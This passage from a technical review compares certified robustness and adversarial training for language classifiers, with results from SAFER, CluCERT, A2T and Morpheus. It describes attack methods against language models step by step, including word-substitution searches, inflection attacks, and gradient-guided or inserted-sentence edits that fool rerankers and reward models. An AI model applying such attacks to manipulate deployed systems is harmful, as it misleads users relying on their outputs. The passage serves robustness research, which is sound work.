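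The two kinds of training also left different errors. Changing "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" made the ordinary CNN classify a negative review as positive. Other reviews took many more substitutions, 15 in one case. With certified training, the attack almost always either succeeded after a couple of substitutions or failed. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews where the model's confidence was already low. Before the attack, it had more than 70% confidence in the correct label for only 14% of them, compared with 92% of the ordinary model's errors.

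### Why clean accuracy fell

The certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the ordinary CNN achieved on held-out reviews. Unlike the image models of Yang and colleagues, it underfitted, so dropout would not be expected to help. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. The remaining possible causes are perturbation sets that are too demanding and interval bounds that are too loose.

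Some permitted substitutes change the meaning. In Jia and colleagues' examples, the attack turned "worst" into "toughest", "bad" into "wicked" and "badly written" into "desperately written". A model that has to treat these pairs alike loses evidence it could use to classify ordinary reviews. Training was also stricter than testing, because Jia and colleagues applied the language-model filter only at test time.

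They also considered a simpler design, in which a word and all its neighbours share one vector. The model would then be robust automatically, since substituting a neighbour wouldn't change its input. But the neighbours' own neighbours would have to share that vector too, and a chain of neighbours can lead from a word to its opposite. The design would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Certified training is less drastic because it requires the prediction to stay the same only when words are replaced by their immediate neighbours.

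*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified a CNN on IMDB without interval bounds, and its results are evidence that the bounds were partly to blame. Its method, a form of randomized smoothing, repeatedly replaces every word at random with one of up to K related words and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the vote can't change much, because the two words share most of their random replacements.

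If an attacker changes R words, and those words share fractions q₁ to q_R of their replacements with their synonyms, no answer's share of the vote can change by more than 1 − q₁ · … · q_R. The winning answer is safe if its lead is more than twice that amount. For example, suppose the vote is 97% to 3%, a lead of 94 points. The proof holds for up to 63 changed words if each word shares 99% of its replacements with its synonyms, but only up to 12 if each shares 95%.

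A larger K increases the overlap but lets the random replacements stray further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues measured both effects with a CNN on IMDB:

| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

Between K = 20 and K = 100, certified accuracy rose by almost 16 points while clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Above K = 100, both fell. At K = 100, clean accuracy was within a point of the 89% that Jia and colleagues report for their ordinary CNN, which suggests that much of their 8-point loss came from the training method.

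The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues built their own lists of synonyms, on which the method of Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 79.7% instead of 74.2%. The proof by Ye and colleagues is also statistical, since it relies on a sample of random versions. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), by a rival team, reports that the smoothing method did worse in its tests, where clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness.

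### Stability against fidelity

The merged vocabulary is an extreme case of a conflict that *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes between stability and fidelity. The paper's method, designed for typos, gives each word a code and passes only the codes to the model. An encoding is stable if a sentence and all its misspelt versions get the same codes, and it has high fidelity if different sentences get different codes. Giving every word the same code is perfectly stable but useless. If each word has its own code, no information is lost, but the encoding is unstable, because "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", which can't share a code with both.

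Jones and colleagues built two encodings. The first maximises stability by putting any two words that share a typo into the same cluster, which produces long chains like those among synonyms. The second starts with each word in its own cluster and merges clusters as long as this improves

γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability.

Both terms give frequent words more weight. Merging a rare word such as "abet" with "at" reduces fidelity only slightly, because the model can treat the shared code as "at" and will usually be right. Merging two frequent words reduces fidelity a lot. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

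Jones and colleagues tested the encodings with BERT on six language-understanding tasks. The attacker could make one typo in every word but could not change its first or last letter. Most sentences had so few possible encodings that the researchers could test them all, so the figures for the two encodings are nearly exact robust accuracies. The other figures are accuracies under attack.

| Defence, with BERT | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with typos |
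|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Data augmentation | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Typo corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Encoding with maximum stability | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Balanced encoding | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The balanced encoding lost 10.1 points of clean accuracy. Jones and colleagues trained BERT on the codes in the ordinary way, so the loss came from information the codes leave out, not from loose bounds. The balanced encoding still had higher clean and robust accuracy than the most stable one. Some instability was worth accepting, because a model can't be robustly correct on an input if the codes leave out the information it needs to classify that input at all.

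Some of the loss may be avoidable, because the encodings treat each word in isolation, whereas a person who reads "my aut lives in Leeds" uses the other words to recover "aunt". Jones and colleagues suggest adding context as a next step, but each word's encoding would then also have to stay the same when the surrounding words contain typos.

### Certificates for transformers and large language models

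Interval bounds have not scaled well to larger models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, they gave no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. Work on tighter calculations continues, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it needs only the model's outputs. Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT on IMDB, compared with a clean accuracy of 91% for ordinary BERT. Clean accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy, so smoothing lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.7 points in this test. The 2019 CNN lost more than twice as much and started from a lower accuracy.

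*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to inserted, deleted and reordered words. On IMDB, the paper's ordinary BERT had 91.5% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy against synonyms was 89.6% with little random noise, 83.6% with a medium amount and 78.8% with a lot. More noise can certify larger changes, so a high certified accuracy may cover only small ones. At each noise level, certified accuracy fell as the permitted change grew, reaching zero beyond a certain size.

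*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified the robustness of ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model, using only its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each text. On average, the majority answer provably stayed the same with up to 1.58 words changed in sentences from film reviews (SST-2), 3.51 in news articles (AG News) and 1.16 in mathematical word problems.

These guarantees are weaker than those of interval bounds. They hold with 95% confidence, and they apply to a shortened text, because the method first asks a language model to pick out the most informative words. They also depend on a factor γ (unrelated to the one above) between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the answers remain when the method replaces words. For a task with two answers, the proof requires

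p − γ · Δ > 0.5,

where p is the winning answer's share of the vote and Δ is the chance that a random version keeps at least one of the attacker's words. Take a text of ten words, of which the method keeps three at random, and suppose that every version gets the same answer. With γ = 1, the proof covers one changed word. With γ = 0.5, it covers seven. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the value chosen for γ.

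It is also unclear how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured clean accuracy on a different model, Vicuna, and found 91.0% on the review sentences and 84.3% on the news articles, but they compared only defended models. The TextBugger attack still succeeded on 41.3% of the review sentences.

Other recent work certifies much smaller networks against changes to individual characters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) limits how far a convolutional classifier's scores can move for each character inserted, deleted or replaced. If the top score leads by enough, these changes cannot alter the classifier's answer, and checking this takes a single run of the network. On news articles, certified accuracy was 38.8% for one changed character and 13.9% for two. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026),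 a review of such methods, describes this classifier in its section on language models.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the changes on its list. Jia and colleagues' lists include some changes of inflection, because different forms of a word often have similar vectors. Their attack produced "The three leads was all good actors" and "too many time", which resemble forms that speakers of several varieties use. But they built the lists from distances between vectors, not from descriptions of any variety, so the lists include some inflections and omit others. A model certified on them has no guarantee for the omitted inflections or for dropped or added words.

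Certificates against character edits or deleted words can cover some of these forms. Turning "scheduled" into "schedule" takes one character edit, but turning "Sue is singing" into "Sue singing" takes three, counting the space, and certified accuracy had already fallen to 13.9% at two edits. *Text-CRS* (Zhang et al.) can, for example, certify a text against the deletion of any two words. That would cover a review that omits *is* twice but not three times.

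Such a certificate also covers deletions that no speaker would treat as harmless. If a model's prediction for "The film is not good" is certified against any single deletion, the model must make the same prediction for "The film is good". Deleting *is* and deleting *not* are equally large edits, but only deleting *is* preserves the meaning. A guarantee suited to speakers of a variety would need a list of allowed changes based on that variety's grammar.

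## Adversarial training of pretrained language models

Most attempts to make a pretrained model such as BERT robust give up the guarantee that certified training provides. Developers instead fine-tune the model on altered text and then test it with attacks, which is simpler and works with any model design. Studies disagree about how this affects clean accuracy. Several report a loss of one or two points, sometimes with larger losses on text from a new source, while others report small gains. Differences in the strength of the perturbations and in how often they change the right answer explain only part of the disagreement.

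### Three ways to train on altered text

Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training texts before training starts, without using the model being trained. In back-translation, a program translates each text into another language, such as German, and back, so "a dull film" might become "a boring movie". Another method, SSMBA, hides some of the words and uses a language model to fill the gaps. Each copy keeps the label of its original.

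The second approach, adversarial training on attacked sentences, is expensive because each search for an error may query the model many times. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a cheaper version called A2T. After one ordinary pass through the training data, it repeats these steps before each further pass:

1. Pick a training text and compute how strongly the model's loss depends on each word.
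2. Starting with the most influential word, try up to 20 near-synonyms.
3. Reject any version that changes a word's part of speech, alters more than 10% of the words or differs too much in meaning according to a small language model.
4. Stop when the model gives a wrong answer, or after 200 queries.
5. Add each successful attack to the training data with the original label.

Training then gives equal weight to the losses on original and attacked texts. In a speed test, the A2T search took about 6,000 seconds, compared with 17,300 for TextFooler, an older attack that ranks words by deleting them one at a time. Yoo and Qi also tested a variant, A2T-MLM, in which BERT proposes replacement words based on the surrounding text. These words fit the grammar but do not always preserve the meaning. For example, BERT could replace "good" with "bad" in "The film was good."

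The third approach leaves the words alone and shifts their vectors slightly. It solves a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the word vectors of a training text, y for its label and L for the loss. The inner maximisation finds the shift δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the shifted vectors. Because vectors can move by any amount in any direction, the model's gradient gives the direction of the shift, and no search through synonyms is necessary.

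A standard way to find the shift is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes k small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest and pulls the result back if it goes beyond ε. In the invented one-word review from the section on certified training, "good" had the vector (1, 1) and a score of 0.5, which gave a loss of 0.47. Three steps of length 0.1 move the vector to about (0.73, 1.13). The loss rises to 0.56, 0.67 and then 0.78, and the score becomes negative, so the model misclassifies the review. PGD training updates the weights using only the last loss, 0.78. FreeLB, a method from 2019, takes the same steps but uses the average of the three losses, 0.67.

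The averaging makes FreeLB a milder form of training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, show that, for small steps,

loss at the shifted points ≈ ordinary loss + (1/α) · Σₜ wₜ‖δₜ‖²,

where δₜ is the shift at step t and α is the step size. PGD gives every step a weight wₜ of 1. FreeLB gives step t a weight of (k − t + 1)/k, because an early shift affects all the later losses but the last shift affects only one. With three steps, the weights add up to 3 for PGD and 2 for FreeLB. The second term penalises a model whose loss rises steeply when its word vectors move, and a larger step size makes the penalty larger relative to the ordinary loss.

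### A comparison on reviews

The most direct comparison of the three approaches is by Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on one of two collections of film reviews, IMDB or MR, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They tested each model on new reviews from the same collection and on Yelp reviews of businesses. For word-vector training they used two methods related to FreeLB, called PGD-AT and LDS. PGD-AT adds the loss at the shifted point to the ordinary loss. LDS penalises the model for answering the original and the shifted text differently, as TRADES does for images.

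The last two columns of the table show the attack success rate, averaged over four word-substitution attacks. This rate is the share of texts on which an attack finds an error, so lower is better.

| Training | IMDB model on IMDB | IMDB model on Yelp | MR model on MR | MR model on Yelp | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
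| Augmentation: SSMBA | 93.5% | 91.2% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 61.0% | 60.3% |
| Augmentation: back-translation | 93.4% | 91.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Attacked sentences: A2T | 92.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| Attacked sentences: A2T-MLM | 92.7% | 89.2% | 83.9% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| Attacked sentences: BERT-Attack | 92.6% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| Word vectors: LDS | 93.2% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
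| Word vectors: PGD-AT | 93.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 88.2% | 66.2% | 60.5% |

Training on attacked sentences lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points on IMDB and by 0.7 to 1.7 points on MR. The losses on Yelp were larger, reaching 6.7 points for a model trained on MR with BERT-Attack. Testing that model only on MR would have missed most of the loss. Augmentation changed clean accuracy by at most 0.7 points in either direction. PGD-AT improved it by 0.3 to 1.3 points in all four tests, whereas LDS lost more than 5 points when trained on MR and tested on Yelp.

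Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacked sentences gives the best protection, because no other approach can train the model on the same kind of change the attacker makes. Their results only partly support this. Back-translation gave the lowest attack success on IMDB by a wide margin, and was within half a point of the best on MR. They suggest that back-translation can produce more varied copies of IMDB's reviews because the reviews are long.

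They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to word-by-word attacks that change a review's meaning but keep its old label. Back-translation and SSMBA change the meaning less often because they take the whole sentence into account. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how many of the attacked training reviews had changed meaning.

PGD-AT shifted word vectors only slightly, which probably explains both why it improved clean accuracy and why it did little for robustness. Altinisik and colleagues limited the shifts to a length of 0.003, while replacing a word moves its vector much further. The results for individual attacks are consistent with this explanation. On IMDB, PGD-AT lowered the success rate of A2T, an attack that permits only close synonyms and few changes, from 59.5% to 43.0%, but TextFooler's rose from 80.6% to 94.7%.

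Altinisik and colleagues offer a second explanation for the gain in clean accuracy, which is that word-vector training makes individual neurons specialise in grammatical categories. For each part of speech, they picked the neurons most associated with it and checked whether the words that most activated those neurons belonged to it. For comparative adjectives, 3 of 9 words matched in ordinary BERT and 7 of 13 after PGD-AT. For past-tense verbs, however, all 5 matched in ordinary BERT and none after PGD-AT. These results are weak evidence about why a model judges reviews better, because the counts are small and the models tested had learnt to label parts of speech.

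The approaches also differ in computing time. Ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB took 79 minutes, augmentation took 2 to 3.5 hours, and word-vector training took a little under 3 hours. Training on attacked sentences took 25 to 27 hours.

### Why studies disagree about the cost

Yoo and Qi had reported a year earlier that A2T usually improves clean accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, and clean accuracy rose in six of the eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The two exceptions were both on SNLI, the inference task. With the A2T-MLM variant, clean accuracy fell in all eight cases. Two of their datasets are the ones that Altinisik and colleagues used, so the results for BERT can be set side by side:

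| Change in BERT's clean accuracy | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|
| A2T, Yoo and Qi | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| A2T, Altinisik and colleagues | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| A2T-MLM, Yoo and Qi | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| A2T-MLM, Altinisik and colleagues | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The two teams report similar results for the variant that lets BERT choose the words, but different results for the one that uses synonyms. Altinisik and colleagues report using the settings from the original paper, so the cause of the disagreement isn't obvious. MR has only about 1,000 test reviews, so the standard error at 85% accuracy is roughly 1.1 points, and the differences there may be due to chance. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews and a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the differences there are too large to come from the choice of test reviews, though they could come from variation between training runs. A gain or loss of half a point in a single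 study of this kind is weak evidence either way.

Yoo and Qi's own comparison is more informative, because it changes only the source of the replacement words. They believe that A2T-MLM lowers accuracy more because it more often produces texts whose meaning has changed. The differences between tasks support this explanation. With A2T-MLM, BERT lost 0.9 points on IMDB but 2.4 on SNLI, and RoBERTa lost 0.6 and 3.0. One word often decides whether a sentence follows from another, while a long review usually contains other evidence of the writer's opinion. The boundary theory of Zhang and colleagues predicts the same pattern.

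If changed meanings cause the loss, perturbations that don't change the correct label should cause little loss. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested such perturbations in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*. Their model labels medical articles by study design, for example as randomised controlled trials. The disease or drug under study shouldn't affect that label, but the model had learnt to rely on such words. Its F1 score, which here balances missed labels against wrong ones, fell from 0.668 to 0.573 when the team replaced every recognised term of this kind with another of the same type and also deleted, inserted and swapped words at random.

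Ming and colleagues then replaced the medical terms in half of the training articles with general markers such as "chemical" or "disorder". They also added a second classifier that predicts an article's topic, and trained the shared part of the network to make that prediction fail. They call this "adversarial" training, although it involves no attacked text. Together, these changes raised the score on altered articles to 0.604 and the clean score to 0.671. The clean gain is tiny but statistically significant, given the 33,205 test articles. Hiding the terms in every training article, without the second classifier, lowered the clean score to 0.661, which suggests that some of the hidden terms carried useful information.

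Attack strength explains another part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 review sentences with PGD and FreeLB at a range of step sizes. As the steps grew, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, and with very large steps training failed. PGD reached higher accuracy under attack than FreeLB but lowered clean accuracy more, as expected from its heavier penalty. Earlier papers that reported gains on both measures typically used three small steps, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that such small shifts help robustness much. The PGD-AT results of Altinisik and colleagues, with better clean accuracy and almost no added robustness, seem to fall at the weak end of this range.

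Strength can't be the whole explanation, because one of Yoo and Qi's models improved on both measures by a useful amount. On IMDB, A2T training raised BERT's clean accuracy by 0.5 points and cut the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7%. The success rate of TextFooler, which the model had not trained on, fell from 85.0% but was still high at 66.0%. On MR, TextFooler's success rate barely changed (91.6% before, 90.6% after).

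The choice of model and baseline explains less. BERT and RoBERTa responded similarly to A2T, and the two teams' ordinarily trained BERT models had similar clean accuracies. The gain also doesn't seem to come simply from having more training examples. Yoo and Qi also trained models on about as many new examples from SSMBA or back-translation, and BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB stayed within 0.03 points of ordinary training.

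Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five models to judge whether Arabic tweets were positive or negative. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, they report that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 1–2% and lengthened training by 25–40%. On a test set of about 1,080 tweets, that loss of accuracy amounts to 11 to 22 more errors. The 1–2% figure is an overall estimate, since their table of results after adversarial training repeats the clean accuracies from before it.

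The benefit in the Arabic study depended heavily on the attack. For AraBERT, a model trained mostly on standard Arabic, accuracy on paraphrased tweets rose from 14% to 52%. When the attack added vowel marks, which Arabic writers usually leave out, accuracy rose only from 2% to 23%, still 71 points below the clean score of 94%.

### Training that raises accuracy and lowers robustness

Clean accuracy and robustness can also move in opposite directions in models that aren't trained for robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect gender bias, political bias or hate speech. They fine-tuned each model either directly on 600 examples of its target task, or first on 12,000 examples of a related task and then on the 600. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with TextFooler and A2T.

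The extra stage raised clean accuracy in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and the attack success rate in 25. Both rose in 18. For GPT-2 on gender bias, clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, and the attack success rate from 39.7% to 47.8%. Accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%, so the model became less accurate for people whose text resembled the attacks, despite its higher clean accuracy.

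The attack success rate counts only texts that the model got right before the attack, so it can rise even when accuracy under attack doesn't fall. For the medium-sized GPT-2 on the same task, attack success rose from 45.2% to 49.1%, but clean accuracy also rose, from 74.3% to 80.6%, so accuracy under attack stayed at about 41%.

The effect was smaller in larger models of the same family. Attack success, averaged over the three tasks, rose by about 14% in relative terms for BERT and by 3% for BERT-large. Results were mixed for Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, which have 2 to 3 billion parameters. But Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned these models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed, so size may not explain the mixed results. They suggest that a model may forget some of what it learnt in pretraining or pick up shortcuts from the first task, but they didn't test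 either idea.

They also trained BERT on the three tasks in turn with attacked text as 10% of the training examples. After all three tasks, attack success was lower on gender bias than without the attacked examples (26.4% against 33.1%), but higher on hate speech (25.3% against 21.6%). Clean accuracy was 2 points lower on gender bias and almost 6 points higher on political bias. These results are too uneven for a developer to assume that a small share of attacked text would prevent the loss of robustness.

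### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

Robustness to one kind of word substitution may not extend to another. On SNLI, A2T training cut the success rate of the A2T attack on BERT from 53.3% to 15.6%. The success rate of the A2T-MLM attack, which also replaces words but uses BERT to choose the replacements, fell only from 77.9% to 76.7%. On IMDB, the A2T-MLM success rate fell further, from 76.6% to 61.7%.

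Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested transfer between more distant kinds of change. Their models score texts, and one is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance to a query. One attack edits an irrelevant passage piece by piece until it ranks first, using the model's gradients to choose the edits. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up. The table gives their results for the reranker with medium-strength training. More edits mean the model is harder to fool, and ranking quality is a clean score out of 100.

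| Reranker training | Average edits needed | Success of inserted sentences | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Typos and simple word edits | 106 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided edits | 178 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Shifted word vectors (PGD) | 76 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted sentences | 52 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 55 | 21.1% | 62.3 |
| All but paraphrases | 151 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

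Training on gradient-guided edits almost tripled the number of edits that the attacker needed but did not protect against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness but made the model slightly easier to fool with edits. Protection against one kind of attack carried over better to another in a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. Training the reward model on inserted sentences raised the number of simple edits that an attacker needed from 98 to 163. Tamber and colleagues found that training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection across their models, although paraphrases are closer to natural variation than the other changes are.

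None of the methods in the table lowered the reranker's clean score, and most raised it slightly. This is partly because of how Tamber and colleagues chose the training strength. They aimed to set the medium strength where loss on held-out clean data was lowest, which favoured settings that don't reduce clean accuracy. For the reward model, combined training at high strength did raise that loss above its level under ordinary training. The results show that models can gain some robustness without losing clean accuracy, but not how much clean accuracy a developer would lose by training for more robustness. The reranker has 0.6 billion parameters and the reward model 3 billion, so the figures may not hold for the much larger chat models in use in 2026.

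Robustness to substitutions also helps little with the wider grammar and meaning of a sentence. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) argues that robustness tests for language have copied the definition used for images, which only requires a model to ignore small changes. The paper introduces templates for reviews with negation ("This comedy movie is not very bad"), mixed sentiment (a well-acted film that is boring overall) and sarcasm. Many of these sentences contain words that point to the wrong answer, so classifying them correctly depends on how the parts fit together.

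La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks on SST-2 with interval bounds to make them robust, and compared them with ordinary ones. The ordinary networks got about 90% of the standard test sentences right, but often did no better than guessing on template sentences that tested negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. Training for robustness mostly didn't help. On mixed sentiment, the accuracy of one type of network fell from 47% to 29%. The clearest exception was a convolutional network that improved on negation from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. BERT, without any training for robustness, scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that it did better because of its extensive pretraining.

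These networks, with about 40,000 parameters, are too small to be good evidence of how adversarial training would affect BERT itself, but the result shows that a model can be trained to ignore substitutions and still misread ordinary constructions. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added negated sentences to the training data of 30 networks, average accuracy on new negated sentences rose from 49% to 55%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.4%.

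One of the Arabic attacks comes closer to natural variation. It changes letters so that words look as they would in another Arabic dialect, particularly in pronouns. Alajmi and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Clean | Dialect spellings, ordinary training | Dialect spellings, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 64% | 78% |
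| mBERT | 87% | 65% | 80% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 80% | 88% |

Adversarial training recovered about 45% to 70% of the lost accuracy in the three models that had lost the most. Dialect text in the pretraining data did not guarantee robustness. MARBERT and CaMeLBERT were both pretrained on it, but MARBERT lost 2 points and CaMeLBERT lost 31. The attack used spellings generated by a program and did not change vocabulary or grammar, which also differ in dialect writing.

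## Attacks that imitate learner and dialect grammar

In 2020, researchers at Salesforce and universities in Singapore published two papers that linked research on attacks to the needs of people who write second-language English, AAVE or Singlish. The first introduced Morpheus, the inflection attack described at the start, and a way of training against it. The second introduced an encoding that makes a model less sensitive to word endings. The models they tested (BERT, SpanBERT and the translation model Transformer-big) date from 2017 to 2019 and are small by current standards, so the scores are a poor guide to how the chatbots of 2026 would perform. The comparisons between training methods are more likely to hold for newer models.

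### How Morpheus searches

Readers usually still understand sentences with non-standard inflections, and Tan and colleagues argue that a model should cope equally well. Morpheus tests this by going through a sentence and repeating these steps for each noun, verb and adjective:

1. List the word's inflected forms, keeping only those with the same part of speech.
2. Put each form into the sentence and measure the model's loss.
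3. Keep the form that raises the loss most, or the original if none raises it.
4. Stop if the model's output now scores zero. Otherwise, go on to the next word with the change in place.

If the first search doesn't make the model fail, Morpheus searches again from the last word to the first. The table shows the changes Morpheus made to "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", but the losses are invented.

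| Word | Form kept | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| is | are | 0.9 (from 0.3) |
| suspended | suspended | 0.9 |
| team | team | 0.9 |
| scheduled | schedule | 1.6 |
| return | returned | 3.1 |

"Is" has eight forms, "team" has two and the other three words have four each, which makes 1,024 combinations. Morpheus tries at most 22 versions in each pass, because it never returns to a word after choosing its form. It can miss the worst combination, so its scores are upper bounds on the model's worst-case performance. A variant that chose each word's form independently lowered SpanBERT's F1 on answerable questions to 74.38, while the standard search lowered it to 69.47.

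The questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some can't be answered from the passage, and a model should recognise these. Tan and colleagues also tested models trained on SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer. The table gives scores on the answerable questions and on English-to-French translation. In the "random" column, every eligible word has a randomly chosen inflection.

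| Model | Clean | Random | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 91.88 | 91.61 | 82.86 |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |
| Transformer-big (BLEU) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

SpanBERT lost 9 points under attack when it was trained only on answerable questions, and 19 when it could also reply "no answer". Tan and colleagues suggest that the extra option narrows the range of inputs that lead to each correct answer, so a small change to a question is more likely to produce a wrong one. Such a system is likely to tell second-language speakers, wrongly, that it can't answer their questions.

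The translation model was more fragile. Changing two word endings ("warplanes strikes" and "Foxes News") made it translate a sentence about an air strike in Syria into one about Nicolas Sarkozy. The attack also made it return about 1.4% of the English test sentences untranslated.

Random inflections lowered SpanBERT's score by less than 4 points, so most of the 19-point loss came from the search for its weaknesses. These weaknesses were partly specific to SpanBERT: questions altered to fool BERT lowered SpanBERT's F1 on the full question set from 87.71 to 82.49, while questions altered to fool SpanBERT lowered it to 73.26. People don't adapt their grammar to a particular model's weaknesses, so the smaller losses may be closer to what they experience. But random inflection doesn't reflect real usage either, since it can change every noun, verb and adjective in a sentence.

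### Whether a person could have written it

Tan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 130 altered questions and 130 altered news sentences, chosen because they had badly damaged a model's output. Three workers judged whether a native speaker, a second-language speaker, a beginner or no human could have written each one, and rated how likely it was to mean the same as the original.

Workers from the general pool chose "no human" in 6% of their ratings of questions and 4% of their ratings of news sentences. For both, they most often chose a second-language speaker (53–54%). Native speakers of US English chose "no human" more often, for 14% of questions and 9% of news sentences. Almost half of the implausible examples had "am" or "been" in place of "is" or "are".

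Raters found most of the sentences possible, but their ratings don't show that anyone writes them often. Tan and colleagues deliberately mentioned second-language speakers in the question, which may have encouraged that answer. They offered no option for a dialect, so the ratings provide no evidence about AAVE or Singlish in particular.

Native US speakers rated the altered question as at least somewhat unlikely to mean the same as the original in 16% of their ratings, compared with 7% in the general pool. Part of the measured drop in scores may therefore come from changes in the questions' meaning.

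### Adversarial fine-tuning on inflections

Because running Morpheus on every training example would have taken too long, Tan and colleagues used the attacks they had already made on the development and test sets. They kept the altered examples that had lowered a score and counted how often each type of inflection occurred in them. They then made four copies of every training example, giving each noun, verb and adjective a random inflection drawn in proportion to those counts.

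Suppose the counts were 40 for -ing forms and 20 each for base forms, -s forms and past forms. "Return" would then become "returning" in 40% of copies and take each of the other three forms in 20%. The method falls between data augmentation and adversarial training, because it chooses types of inflection that fooled the model but doesn't check whether a particular sentence fools it.

Finally, they trained the finished model further on the originals and copies together. The table shows the results after one and four passes through this data. To get the attack scores after training, they ran Morpheus again on the new model, which is a stricter test than reusing the old altered sentences.

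| Model and test | Before | After one pass | After four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, answerable, clean | 88.52 | 86.80 | 86.15 |
| SpanBERT, answerable, under attack | 69.47 | 82.76 | 82.92 |
| SpanBERT, all questions, clean | 87.71 | 86.00 | 87.08 |
| SpanBERT, all questions, under attack | 73.26 | 82.41 | 84.71 |
| Transformer-big, clean | 43.16 | 39.84 | 40.60 |
| Transformer-big, under attack | 20.57 | 31.43 | 30.82 |

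Tan and colleagues' table doesn't support the claim in their abstract that the training improves robustness "without sacrificing performance on clean data". After one pass, SpanBERT had lost 1.7 points of F1 on answerable questions, and the translation model had lost 3.3 points of BLEU, about 8% of its clean score. Tan and colleagues mention both drops in the body of the paper. Salesforce's blog post about the work, *It's Morphin' Time!*, repeats the claim that performance on Standard English is preserved.

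The losses are still small compared with the gains under attack, which are 13.3 points of F1 and 10.9 points of BLEU. The training would raise a question-answering service's average score if more than about 11% of the questions it received were as damaging as the attacked ones and the rest were ordinary. Real non-standard questions are probably less damaging than the attacked ones, so the share needed is probably higher. Whatever the share, the training would lower scores for users who write only Standard English.

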